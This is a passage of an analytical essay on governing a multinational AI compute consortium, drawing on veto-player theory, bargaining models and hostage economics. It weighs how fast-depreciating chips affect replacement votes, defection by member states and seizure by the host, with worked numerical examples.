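If the alternative is to buy nothing, all three accept any sum up to $4 billion. B always wants a sum between what A and C want, so B's veto never makes a difference, an effect Tsebelis calls absorption.

If the owners will spend $3 billion again, as in the last round, unless they agree otherwise, A will accept only a cut and the other two only an increase, so nothing changes. The owners and their vetoes are the same in both cases, so the different default explains why they reach a deal in one and deadlock in the other.

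A large contributor can also have a veto in practice when the formal rules don't give it one. Two thirds of CERN's members could have approved the LHC without Germany and Britain, but the Council waited six months for them and gave them better terms. A consortium that depends on one member for a fifth of its budget will probably treat that member's consent as necessary.

### What happens if the owners fail to agree

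The standard theory of default outcomes comes from the study of local referendums on public spending. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback budget set by law takes effect. An official who wants to spend as much as possible will propose the largest budget that at least half the voters prefer to the fallback. The official can therefore win approval for a larger budget when the fallback is worse for voters.

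They illustrate this with a highway department that has to demolish an old bridge before building a new one. If the old bridge is nearly useless, voters will accept a very expensive replacement. The better its condition, the less spending they will approve, and if it is good enough they will approve none. A standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same size of new bridge whatever the old one's condition, as long as replacing it was worthwhile.

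Oregon's school budgets provide some evidence that real voters behave like this. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its budget often had to fall back on very little money or none. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's budget. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The evidence comes from one state, and two of the three researchers devised the original theory.

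If Urenco's owners disagreed about new centrifuges, the old ones would keep running and earning money, so no owner would have to accept bad terms in a hurry. The disadvantage is that the owners could also put off a decision. CERN's members have been considering their next collider for twelve years while the LHC continues to work.

An AI cluster quickly loses its share of the world's computing power if its owners buy nothing. Tsebelis uses the term "status quo" but notes that "default outcome" would be more accurate, although the two are usually the same. They differ for a cluster in a race, because its owners can't keep their position by doing nothing.

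Some owners lose more than others if they fail to agree. Suppose two owners can together buy new chips for $8 billion, neither can buy them alone, and the chips would be worth $10 billion to each. If they agree, they split equally the total gain over not agreeing.

- If failure would leave each owner with something worth $4 billion, each pays $4 billion.
- If failure would leave one with $1 billion and the other with $7 billion, the first pays $7 billion and the second pays $1 billion.

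The owner with $7 billion to fall back on might be a country whose companies already run large clusters. An owner that wanted the project to lapse would be even harder to satisfy. The short life of AI chips therefore does the most harm to owners with no alternative, who are often the ones joint ownership is supposed to protect.

But a bad default also makes people more willing to approve a purchase. Romer and Rosenthal discuss a proposal in Congress to review federal programmes from zero at least every five years. They warn that it could increase spending on programmes legislators wanted to keep, because agencies could threaten legislators with getting nothing. Similarly, if a host proposed an expensive new cluster every few years, its partners might agree quickly but resent the price.

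A worldwide limit on training runs, as in the MAGIC proposal, would ease this pressure and give the owners more time to argue.

### The arithmetic of repeated rounds

Even a small risk of failure adds up over many rounds. Suppose each replacement round has a 5% chance of ending the partnership, independently of the others. The chance that the partnership survives n rounds is then 0.95<sup>n</sup>.

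| Time between rounds | Rounds in 30 years | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1 | 95% |
| 5 years | 6 | 74% |
| 3¾ years | 8 | 66% |
| 3 years | 10 | 60% |
| 2 years | 15 | 46% |
| 1 year | 30 | 21% |

The 5% is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. Ten rounds would be as safe as the single round in the first row if each had a risk of about 0.5%. Frequent purchases are probably less risky than rare ones, because each is usually smaller and the owners have done it before. If the risk started at 5% and halved with every round, the chance of surviving ten would be 90%.

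CERN's budgets suggest that routine decisions can be very safe. CERN's *Financial Protocol Annexed to the Convention* requires the director-general to submit a budget to the Council for approval every year, and the Council has now voted on about seventy of them. If each vote had carried a 5% risk of ending CERN, it would have had less than a 3% chance of lasting this long.

The weather centre's record is closer to the case of AI chips but less informative. The centre has replaced its computer eleven times without a known failure. If each replacement carried a 5% risk of failure, there would still be a 57% chance of eleven without one, so the record fits a 5% risk about as well as a 1% risk. The centre also survived, and failed consortia leave fewer histories.

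AI purchases may not become routine the way CERN's budgets have. If the trends described earlier continue, a consortium that wanted to keep its share of the world's AI computing power would need to spend more than nine times as much per year after four years. A parliament that approved the last purchase without much debate might well examine the next one more closely.

The assumption that the rounds are independent is also doubtful. Suppose half of all partnerships never fail, while the other half have a 10% risk in every round. The average risk in the first round is still 5%, but 67% of the partnerships survive ten rounds. By then most of the fragile partnerships have failed, so the average risk in the eleventh round is only 2.6%. A partnership that had survived several rounds would therefore be more likely to survive the next. But one round could also raise the risk in later ones, if the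 losers came to the next round with a grievance.

Partnerships can also end for reasons unrelated to replacing equipment. Iran left Eurodif because of a revolution, years before anyone needed to replace the plant. If a partnership had a 1% chance per year of ending for such reasons, it would have a 74% chance of surviving thirty years. That is about the same as its chance of surviving six replacement rounds with a 5% risk of ending at each, but buying durable equipment would not reduce the yearly risk.

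### Whether frequent bargaining can help

Much research on cooperation between states suggests that repeated dealings help, because a state that expects to need its partners again has a reason to keep its promises. In a shared cluster, a member that secretly broke the rules would gain until the others noticed, and they could then exclude it from the next generation of chips.

James Fearon, a political scientist, accepts this as an account of how states enforce an agreement, but thinks it leaves out how they reach one. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two states that want to cooperate but prefer different deals. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and both bear the cost of having no agreement in the meantime. If they don't settle at once, the average delay in his model is

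D = (x − y) / (r · [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x is what the first state's preferred deal is worth to it each year, and y is what the other deal is worth to it each year. The second state values these deals at 1 − x and 1 − y, so it prefers the second one. The yearly costs of having no deal are c₁ and c₂, and r is the rate at which the states discount the future. In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and r is 10% a year, which gives an average delay of one year. If the states care more about the future and r is 5%, the delay doubles. States have more reason to hold out for their preferred deal when they expect it to last longer.

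Fearon finds that the same logic applies when the benefits last for a fixed time, and that states settle short deals faster. With the payoffs in his example and no discounting, the average delay is one eleventh of the period the deal covers, or about four months for a four-year deal on chips and two years and nine months for a thirty-year deal on centrifuges. Chip owners would argue more often but more briefly, and over thirty years both groups would lose about the same amount of time.

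This result applies only if the owners bargain over each round separately. If they expect the first division of costs to become the rule for later rounds, they will bargain over it as hard as they would over a thirty-year deal. Fearon points out that repeated negotiations do create precedents, which make later agreements easier to reach. A consortium might then have one very difficult round followed by several easy ones, which roughly matches the falling risk in the arithmetic above.

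Fearon also finds that holding out is limited by credible deadlines and by the risk that the others will go ahead alone. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority ran out. A place in a chip maker's order book might have a similar effect if another customer would take it. During the negotiations on Europe's single market, France and Germany raised the prospect of their own free trade area when talks with Britain stalled. Such a threat works only against a partner the others can do without, so it would put little pressure on the host of a cluster or on its largest funder.

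The model allows only two deals, and Fearon acknowledges that states that can offer compromises might settle at once. His cases, mostly from trade and arms control, illustrate the theory without testing it systematically. So I would mainly take from it that frequent rounds do less damage than the veto argument implies, because there is less to win in each.

Barbara Koremenos, who studies how states design treaties, goes further and sees expiry dates as a way to sustain cooperation. *The Continent of International Law* (2016) found that, in a random sample of treaties, the typical one lasts for a limited time, as do over 80% of the economic ones. One reason, according to the model in Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), is that states unsure who will gain most from an agreement can sign it more easily if they know they can renegotiate it later.

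Her main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which raised and steadied the price of coffee by giving each exporting country a quota. The quotas also determined voting weights. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African states expected to grow and wanted shares that could change. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that the dispute would have been intractable without a time limit. Because the agreement would expire, every state could accept it for a few years. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. By 1983, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%.

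Members of a shared AI cluster face the same kind of uncertainty, because nobody knows which of them will benefit most from AI in eight years. An agreement that covered one generation of chips at a time might attract states that would never sign a thirty-year one. Intelsat did something similar after 1973 by adjusting its members' shares every year.

However, a series of short agreements can also stop. The coffee agreements ended after about twenty-five years, when the United States had won the Cold War and no longer needed to support its neighbours' coffee prices. Koremenos counts this as a success because the problem had gone away. But a partnership meant to keep one state from misusing AI would fail if it ended because that state lost interest. Buisseret and Bernhardt warn in *Re-election and Renegotiation* that a newly elected government may not honour what its predecessor signed. With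 rounds every four years or so, many would involve governments that had no part in the previous one.

### The cases compared

| Organisation | Time between replacements | Who must agree | Who pays | If nobody agrees | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco | Decades for a centrifuge, with some work always under way | The board; all three governments for new sites and exports | Urenco, from sales and borrowing | Old centrifuges keep running | No government has left; a long quarrel over exports to Brazil |
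| Eurodif | 33 years, once | France, which held a majority | The French operator and new partners | Old plant keeps running at high cost | A new company, with mostly new partners |
| CERN's machines | About 10 to 20 years | Two thirds of members, but usually near consensus in practice | Members, by national income | Old machines keep running | Machines approved after delays of months or years |
| CERN's computing grid | Servers after about 5 years, with pledges every year | Each agency decides for itself | Each agency | Less computing for the experiments | Two decades of steady renewal |
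| Weather centre | About 4 years | Two thirds of members, paying two thirds of the budget | Members, by national income | Old computer keeps running | Eleven replacements, none known to have failed |
| EuroHPC's LUMI | About 5 years | The countries that choose to join, and EuroHPC | Half EuroHPC, half the group | No successor at the site | Eleven countries for LUMI, six for its successor |
| Intelsat, 1964–73 | About 2 years | Comsat and partners with 12.5% of the votes | Members, by quota | Satellites stay up until they fail | Fast replacement under one owner's veto |
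| Intelsat from 1973 | Several years | Two thirds of votes from at least four governors, or all but three governors | Members, by use | Satellites stay up until they fail | Replacement continued without that veto |

The organisations that replaced equipment most often either had no single-owner veto or gave one only to the largest owner, which wanted the new equipment. The veto argument assumes that each replacement round needs every owner's consent. That was false in all of these organisations, so we can't learn from them what would happen if it were true. The founders may have avoided unanimity because they expected it to cause trouble. If so, the veto argument is a sound warning against writing a unanimity requirement into the rules.

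The default outcomes give less reason for optimism. In nearly every row, the old equipment still did its job if the owners failed to agree. The weather centre could keep its old computer for eight years and still produce good forecasts, but an AI cluster with eight-year-old chips would have almost no role at the frontier.

### What it costs to limit vetoes

Each way of stopping an owner from blocking new chips also makes it harder for that owner to stop the host from misusing them. Sastry and colleagues count a worried member's power to withhold its next contribution as an advantage of joint projects, and the remedies below remove or weaken that power.

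Owners can commit money in advance, as the weather centre's members do with their four-year programme, so that no one can demand a concession for paying. The amount is harder to set for AI chips, because a sum that keeps the cluster's share steady in the first year covers about a ninth of what it needs in the fifth. The owners could agree on a formula that raises the payments, but an owner that grew suspicious of the host would then be paying it more and more. They could instead commit money for only two generations of chips and let owners suspend payment if independent inspectors confirmed a breach of the rules, though they might then quarrel over who the inspectors should be.

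Majority voting most easily removes the vetoes of small owners, which may be the ones worth keeping. Under Forethought's draft treaty, votes are weighted by equity and the United States holds 52%, so a simple majority would let it buy chips alone. If a purchase needed two thirds, the United States would need about 15 more points from partners. The other founders together hold exactly 15, but other shareholders could supply the votes instead, so those founders would have no veto. The United States would still have one, since everyone else together holds only 48%. Intelsat's 1973 rule, which let a purchase pass if all but three governors approved it, would remove the US veto too.

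The owners could also use different rules for buying chips and for using them. A majority could approve a purchase, while large training runs or the release of model weights would need wider consent. I find this the most promising remedy because it reserves the veto for the dangerous decisions. Its weakness is that the host could seize the chips on its territory. Each purchase that a partner can't block increases what the host could take, and a partner's right to refuse a training run offers little protection if the host is willing to ignore it.

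Each replacement lets the partners deal with this by putting the next chips somewhere else, an option that owners of a long-lived plant don't have. CERN's convention lets two thirds of the members move its seat from Geneva to the site of another of its laboratories, so the host has no veto over the move. The weather centre put its new computer in Italy when it replaced the one in Britain. If an AI consortium could place each generation of chips in a different country by a similar vote, a host that behaved badly would lose its position within a few years, though it would still have the old chips until then.

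Buying a part of the cluster every year reduces the damage one failed vote can do. Suppose the owners replace a quarter of the chips each year, keeping the total number constant, and chip speeds continue to double every 1.43 years. If they miss one purchase, the cluster has 62% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. If they instead replace everything every four years and miss that purchase, it has 14%. But buying every year requires four times as many votes and leaves the cluster with four generations of chips. In a training run where every chip has to wait for the slowest, much of the newest chips' speed could be wasted. A worried partner could also do much less to slow the host down by refusing one purchase.

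The last remedy is to let willing owners pay for the others and take over part of their shares, as Intelsat's members could from 1964. With AI chips, this sharply reduces the share of an owner that doesn't pay. Suppose five owners have equal shares in a cluster that is now worth $2 billion, and four of them buy new chips for $10 billion. The fifth owner's share falls from 20% to about 3%. If the old equipment were still worth $9 billion, as a long-lived plant might be, the fifth owner's share would fall only to about 9%.

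A rich host could exploit this by proposing purchases that its partners couldn't afford. After two or three rounds it would own nearly everything without having broken any rules. The owners could guard against this by capping the host's votes, as Intelsat did at 40%, or by giving each founder a fixed vote on how the chips are used, regardless of how much it has paid. Richer owners might refuse to join on those terms, because they would be paying for chips that poorer owners could forbid them to use.

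A better default for when members fail to agree would also help. A consortium could copy Oregon and automatically spend as much on chips as it did in the last round. This would slow the cluster's decline and reduce the pressure on the owners who depend on it. A partner who wanted no more chips at all would then need enough votes to stop the automatic purchase.

### Chip suppliers and exporting states

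A consortium can have veto players outside its membership, however good its voting rules are, because it has to buy its chips from someone. Tsebelis looks for veto players within a country, in its constitution and among the parties in its government. For a consortium, a supplier that prefers other customers can refuse an order or delay it, and the government of the supplier's country can block the export.

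Long-lived equipment reduces this exposure because its owners need the supplier less often. France needed the consent of Britain, Germany and the Netherlands to get centrifuges for the plant that replaced Eurodif's, but could then expect to run them for decades. LUMI's owners had to find a chip supplier again after about five years. A consortium can't remove an outside veto by changing its own voting rules, so the number of replacements matters more for outside vetoes than for the owners' vetoes.

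In most current proposals, the government with the strongest veto from outside the consortium would also be a member. Under Belfield's plan, the United States would host the cluster, make the final decisions and be home to the main chip designers. Each role would give the US government a way to block a replacement, but under the absorption rule it counts as only one veto player. Taking away its majority in the consortium would change little if it could still refuse to supply the chips. A European cluster, such as the one Petropoulos and colleagues propose, would have no American member, but it could still need American chips, and therefore American permission, every few years.

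Allies with important chip industries would also have a veto outside the consortium, because they could refuse to supply parts. This might protect them better than a vote on the consortium's board, since a host that seized a cluster still couldn't force a foreign factory to supply the next one. The protection would work slowly, because the seized chips would stay useful for years, and it would be weak if the host could make the missing parts itself.

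The best model for limiting outside vetoes is the clause in the Treaty of Cardiff that protects Urenco's and Orano's right to buy as many centrifuges as they certify they need. An AI consortium could ask chip makers and their governments for a similar promise before it built anything. Such a promise would stop the exporting governments from cutting off a project that turned dangerous, so they would probably insist on exceptions. For example, they could guarantee supplies only while inspectors certified that the cluster was following its rules.

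## Can equipment that loses value quickly serve as a hostage?

AI chips can serve as a hostage for a few years after each purchase. As chips in another country age, their owner has less to lose by leaving the shared facility, but the host also has less to gain by seizing them. A plant that keeps its value for decades gives its foreign owners a stronger reason to stay, but it also remains worth seizing for longer.

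### How a hostage makes a promise believable

The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who now wants to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, quotes Schelling's solution. The prisoner confesses to something he could be blackmailed for or, if he has nothing to confess, does such a thing in front of the kidnapper.

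Raub models the idea as a simple game. Keeping a promise is worth R to the person who makes it, and breaking it is worth T, which is more. Before anyone has to trust him, he can pledge something he values at K, which he loses only if he breaks the promise. The pledge makes keeping the promise the better choice if K is greater than T − R. For example, if an employee would gain €20,000 by quitting straight after an expensive course, a contract that made him repay €25,000 for doing so would keep him in his job.

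The game assumes that the pledge's value, K, stays the same and that the giver loses the pledge only by cheating. But chips lose value, and if the host can take them whenever it likes, the giver can lose them without cheating.

Raub notes that real pledges are usually limited in value, although in this simple game a person would pledge anything. One likely reason is that an honest person can also fail to meet an obligation. Spain fell behind on its CERN payments because of economic difficulties, and under a harsher rule it could have lost a large stake without cheating anyone.

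### The stay-or-leave condition

An owner that breaks its agreement loses its share of the existing equipment and its future as a member. It stays as long as

F + M > G

- F is its forfeitable stake, meaning the part of its share in the present equipment that it would lose.
- M is what future membership is worth to it today, after it has paid its future contributions. M leaves out the use of the present equipment, which F already covers.
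- G is what it would gain by leaving or by seizing the equipment.

F depends on the exit rules as well as on prices. CERN gives a departing state no refund, so the state forfeits its whole share. If the other owners had to buy out a departing member at a fair price, F would be close to zero no matter how long the equipment lasted.

If membership brings a net benefit of m each year, the interest rate is r, and the project has a chance q of ending in any year, then

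M = m(1 − q) / (r + q)

With a benefit of $0.3 billion a year and interest of 5%, M is $1.8 billion if the yearly chance of ending is 10%, but only $0.4 billion if that chance is 40%.

According to *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978), companies also rely on the value of future dealings. One firm pays another more than it needs to, and the second behaves well as long as the future premiums are worth more than what it would gain by cheating once. This breaks down if both know which deal will be the last. The second firm would cheat in that deal, so neither would rely on trust in the deal before it, and so on back to the first deal.

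Members of an AI consortium would face the same problem if they expected their current chips to be the last. M would be close to zero, and only F would keep them from leaving. A hostage therefore matters most when members doubt that the project has a future.

### Five owners of a $10 billion cluster

Suppose five owners each hold a $2 billion stake in $10 billion worth of chips, and a rival project offers any of them $1.1 billion to defect. If M, the value of staying apart from the stake, is $1.8 billion, all five stay even without a hostage. If M is $0.4 billion, an owner stays only while its stake is worth more than $0.7 billion.

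| Equipment | Stake after 3 years | Stake after 5 years | How long an owner stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that lose 30% of their value each year | $0.69 billion | $0.34 billion | Just under 3 years |
| Chips that lose value evenly over 8 years | $1.25 billion | $0.75 billion | Just over 5 years |
| Chips whose price does not fall | $2 billion | $2 billion | As long as the price holds |
| A plant written off evenly over 40 years | $1.85 billion | $1.75 billion | 26 years |

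A fall of 30% a year is slightly steeper than second-hand prices for the A100 and H100 suggest. If the owners replaced such chips every five years, each would have reason to defect during about two of those years. The risk of defection would be greatest just before a replacement round, when a stake is worth $0.34 billion and an owner must pay another $2 billion to stay in.

The owners could instead replace a fifth of the chips every year. If new chips always cost the same, the fleet would be worth about 55% of its purchase price just after each delivery and 39% just before the next. Each stake would fall from $1.11 billion to $0.78 billion between deliveries, which is always enough to keep its owner from leaving.

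The average value of a stake is about 47% of the purchase price, whether the owners replace equipment yearly or buy everything at once. Yearly replacement only keeps the value steadier. If the rival offered $1.6 billion, an owner would need a stake of $1.2 billion to stay. A stake would never be worth that much under yearly replacement, but it would be for nearly a year and a half if the owners bought everything at once.

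If chip prices don't fall at all, the hostage argument fails for the absent owners, because their stakes remain worth $2 billion. Rental prices rose in 2026, which makes this less implausible than it once seemed, but it isn't a safe assumption over five years.

### Resale value and value in use

The stakes in the table are based on the chips' resale value. An owner that leaves loses the use of the chips, which can be worth much more.

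Klein and colleagues explain the difference with a printing press. A publisher pays the press's owner $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and moving it elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day, so the owner earns $3,000 a day more by keeping it where it is. Economists call this excess a quasi-rent.

Chips in a powered building can also earn a quasi-rent. Suppose the cluster would sell for $1.7 billion after five years but could earn $1.5 billion a year for three more years if left in place. Ignoring interest, each owner's share would be worth $0.9 billion in use but $0.34 billion if sold second-hand. That is enough to keep an owner from defecting in this example, though the extra value would vanish if rents collapsed.

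A quasi-rent also exposes its owner to pressure. In the printing example, if another publisher nearby would pay $3,500 a day, the first publisher can push the price it pays down almost to that level, taking up to $2,000 a day from the press's owner. Klein and colleagues see this danger as a reason for companies to merge with their suppliers. Similarly, the more a member of an AI consortium would lose by leaving, the more the others can demand from it. A member that could sell its share to another state would be harder to pressure, but it would also have less to lose by leaving.

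### Why the host is different

Chips kept abroad serve as a hostage that discourages their absent owners from breaking the agreement, but they also give the host a reason to break it. If one of the five owners hosts the whole cluster, it loses no equipment by breaking the agreement and can take the other four's shares, which are worth $8 billion when the chips are new.

Suppose continued cooperation with its partners is worth $3 billion to the host. If the chips lose 30% of their value a year, they will be worth $3 billion after two years and nine months, and from then on the host would lose more than it gained by seizing them. A 40-year plant would take 25 years to reach that point, and chips that held their price would never reach it.

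The host is therefore most tempted to seize the chips just after a purchase, while the absent owners are most tempted to leave just before one. Yearly replacement kept the absent owners from leaving, but it would keep the host's gain from seizure between $3.1 billion and $4.4 billion, so the host would always have reason to seize the chips. Of the remedies considered so far, only making the future partnership more valuable helps with both problems.

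A seized cluster also becomes less important as others buy newer chips. If the world's AI computing power kept growing at its recent rate, the cluster's share would fall by more than 90% within three years, so a host that couldn't buy replacements would have only a brief advantage.

This is much more reassuring about a small host that imports its chips than about the United States, which is home to the main chip designers and could probably renew a seized cluster. Even a host that could not renew the cluster might need it for only a few months to train one dangerous model, since Meta's figures on interruptions cover 54 days of training.

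Partners could make a seizure less useful by keeping control of something the chips need. Klein and colleagues describe how the ice-cream chain Tastee-Freez made its franchisees buy all their equipment except a patented feeder, which it rented to them for a dollar a month. Without the feeder, the rest of the equipment had little resale value, so franchisees had a strong reason to follow the rules. In an AI cluster, the other owners could hold a software key that the chips needed at regular intervals, so a host that seized the building would also have to break the software lock to keep using them.

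### What a hostage should be worth to its holder

The economist Oliver Williamson studied how companies protect their agreements, including what makes a good hostage. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), he argues that commitments are believable mainly when they involve specialised investments that are hard to reverse. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he develops this into a model in which a hostage is worth h to its giver and αh to its holder, with α between 0 and 1.

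In the model, a buyer orders a product, but can cancel after the supplier has invested in special equipment. Suppose the equipment costs $10 and making the product costs another $30. The product will turn out to be worth anything from nothing to $100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. The supplier charges enough to break even on average, and keeps the hostage if the buyer cancels. Williamson's formulas then give these results:

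| Hostage | Price | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $12.50 |
| Worth $10 to the buyer and nothing to the supplier | $45.50 | $10.80 |
| Worth $10 to both | $40 | $14.50 |

A hostage that is useless to the supplier makes the buyer worse off than having none. The buyer still loses the hostage when it cancels, but the supplier gets no compensation and so charges more. The best hostage in this model is money, which is worth the same to both.

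Williamson also gives some well-known advice that points the other way. A king who cherishes two daughters equally and must give one as a hostage should send the ugly one, because the holder will be less inclined to keep her. Strictly, the advice applies only when the hostage is meant to show that the giver is reliable. But Williamson also warns that a holder may provoke a breach or exploit a technicality to keep a valuable hostage. Where that danger is serious, a good hostage is worth more to its giver than to its holder.

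The risk that the host will seize the hostage is serious for a shared AI cluster, because no court could easily stop a powerful host. Chips make poor hostages because the host could sell them, rent them out or train its own models on them. This puts α, the share of the hostage's value that the host would gain by seizing it, close to 1. It could be above 1 if the host expected a military advantage. Williamson leaves values above 1 out of his model because both sides could then gain from a sale, but partners who joined to keep the host from having sole control would presumably refuse to sell.

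Centrifuges are better hostages than chips if the host only wants to sell them. Their design is secret, no open market exists for them, and treaties restrict who may have the technology. They are no better if the host wants to use them, since it could keep the plant running, as France did with the Eurodif plant after Iran stopped paying. A host that wanted nuclear weapons might value the centrifuges more than its partners did. Both are therefore poor hostages if the host wants power, and centrifuges stay useful for much longer.

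### Deadlock as a punishment

Joint ownership can also discourage cheating, because owners who quarrel can lose the use of the asset. In this branch of economics, joint ownership means that nobody can use the asset unless every owner agrees. This is stricter than holding shares in a company that decides by majority.

Joint ownership is a bad arrangement for partners who deal with each other only once. *Reputation And The Allocation Of Ownership* (Halonen-Akatwijuka, 2002) finds that it can be a good one for partners in a long relationship, because a breakdown hurts them so much. But it also maximises what each can gain by cheating. It works best when investment is inelastic, meaning that the partners would invest about the same amount whatever share of the returns they expected. An earlier version, *Reputation and allocation of ownership* (Halonen, 1995), finds that partnership and a "hostage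 type solution" arise when the costs of investing are very elastic, meaning that they rise steeply as the partners invest more. A breakdown hurts less if the partners can renegotiate ownership afterwards.

*Partnerships based on Joint Ownership* (Blonski and Herbold, 2024) gives a numerical example in which the mechanism fails. Two partners who cooperate produce a surplus of 17 a year. After a quarrel, they keep dealing with each other but stop cooperating. The surplus then falls to 14 under joint ownership, but to 11 if one partner owns the asset alone, because he wastes effort on making it more valuable to outsiders. Private ownership is therefore the harsher punishment for ending cooperation.

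Blonski and Herbold think partners who fall out usually separate. In their version of the example, separation costs 8 a year whoever owns the asset, but joint owners must also pay to haggle over who gets it. Patient partners therefore have slightly more reason to cooperate if they own the asset jointly.

Haggling is especially expensive when the asset is losing value. If chips lose 30% a year, a six-month deadlock over the new $10 billion cluster would cost its owners about $1.6 billion. The same delay would take only $125 million off the value of a 40-year plant. A six-month deadlock that began when the chips were five years old would still cost their owners about $275 million. On this theory, fast depreciation gives the owners more reason to avoid a quarrel, which is the opposite of the hostage argument's conclusion. No one seems to have tested the theory on a consortium of states.

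The theory also requires the chips to stand idle during the dispute. Owning shares in a building abroad doesn't guarantee this, because the host could keep using the chips while its partners objected. The kill switches MacAskill proposes would come closer to guaranteeing it, if the host couldn't disable them, but they would let any one government stop the cluster to demand a concession.

Unlike the chips, the models that the cluster trains can be copied, and if every member already had a copy, nobody could deny the models to a member that left. In *Reputation and Ownership of Public Goods*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Pafilis study arrangements in which no owner can restrict another's access, and find that these also give the strongest punishment when investment is inelastic. However, their result is about public goods, and a secret AI model is hardly a public good.

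### The site and power supply

The building and its power supply would give absent owners a reason to stay for longer than the chips would. On the Bank of Italy estimate, they cost about half as much as the servers, so a site for the $10 billion cluster would cost $5 billion, or $1 billion for each owner. If the owners wrote this off over 25 years, each share would still be worth $0.8 billion after five years. In the example, that alone would be enough to keep an owner from leaving. A member that left might also have to wait years for another site with enough power.

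But a shared site is a good hostage only for the owners that don't host it, because the host could seize it. The four absent owners' shares would be worth $3.2 billion after five years, and the host would always gain more from seizing the site than from continuing the partnership. The host also already controls the land and the electricity grid.

### Cash deposits

Each owner could place a cash deposit with a neutral party and lose it by breaking the agreement. Cash doesn't wear out, and the owners can adjust the size of the deposits as the chips age. In the example, where M is $3 billion for the host and $0.4 billion for the others, they would need at least the following deposits.

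| Years since purchase | Value of the host's prize | Deposit from the host | Deposit from each absent owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8 billion | $5 billion | None |
| 1 | $5.6 billion | $2.6 billion | None |
| 2 | $3.9 billion | $0.9 billion | None |
| 3 | $2.7 billion | None | $0.01 billion |
| 4 | $1.9 billion | None | $0.2 billion |
| 5 | $1.3 billion | None | $0.4 billion |

The absent owners' deposits look affordable, but the host's first deposit is two and a half times what it paid for its chips. A government might struggle to explain to its parliament why so much money had to be held abroad. The host would get the money back within three years, but would have to deposit it again for the next purchase.

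Who keeps the money matters even more. France held the money from Iran's $1 billion loan when the two countries fell out, and the courts froze it for years. A deposit in the host's own banks would not protect against the host. A neutral bank would need a rule for deciding who had broken the agreement, and the owners would probably disagree about that in any serious case. They could ask independent inspectors to decide, but a host might not accept inspectors whose decision could cost it $5 billion.

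### Rights to the next chips

A right to take part in the next purchase has an advantage over existing chips, because the host can't seize chips that haven't been made yet. The right also gains value as the purchase approaches, which is useful because the old chips are worth least then. Suppose the right will be worth $0.5 billion to an owner at the next purchase, beyond the price it pays, and the project has a 40% chance of ending in any year, as in the case where M was $0.4 billion. With interest at 5%, the right is worth only $0.03 billion five years before the purchase, $0.16 billion two years before and the full $0.5 billion just before it.

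In the example, if the right comes on top of the $0.4 billion, an owner has reason to stay for the whole five years. The combined value of the stake and the right is lowest after about four years, when the stake has fallen to $0.48 billion and the right, still a year away, is worth $0.29 billion. The total is then $0.77 billion, just above the $0.7 billion needed to give the owner a reason to stay.

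The right is worth little to a member that can easily buy chips on its own or doesn't want more. Its value also depends on the consortium being able to get chips, so a supplier or an exporting government could suddenly make it worthless by cutting off supply.

### Hostages that nobody hands over

Some hostages stay with the party that gives them. In Raub's example, an employee buys a house near a new job. The employer never holds the house, but the employee would face the cost of moving again if they quit for a job far away.

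Williamson describes a version for two companies that supply each other. Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay $2 for something that costs $1 to make, then finds it is worth only $1.90 to them. The buyer would rather refuse it, although the two companies together would gain 90 cents from the sale. If the buyer also sells to the supplier on the same terms, it would lose that profitable sale by refusing, so it accepts. Each company keeps its own specialised equipment, so neither can take the other's.

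The owners of an AI cluster could do something similar by putting a fifth of the chips in each of their countries, with every owner holding a fifth of each site. An owner that seized the chips on its territory when they were new would gain $1.6 billion worth from the others, but lose its shares in the other four sites, also worth $1.6 billion. Both sums fall at the same rate as the chips age, so no owner would ever come out ahead in hardware by seizing chips, and the value of future membership gives each one a reason to stay.

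Forethought's draft treaty comes close to this. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and half of the computing capacity would be in the other founders' countries. If the equity covered every site equally and the whole system was worth $10 billion, the United States would gain $2.4 billion in chips by seizing the half at home and forfeit $2.6 billion in chips abroad. The loss would stay slightly larger than the gain at any chip price. The other founders would have to be willing to shut the Americans out and able to keep their half running without American help. Splitting the chips would also make it harder to train one very large model on all of them.
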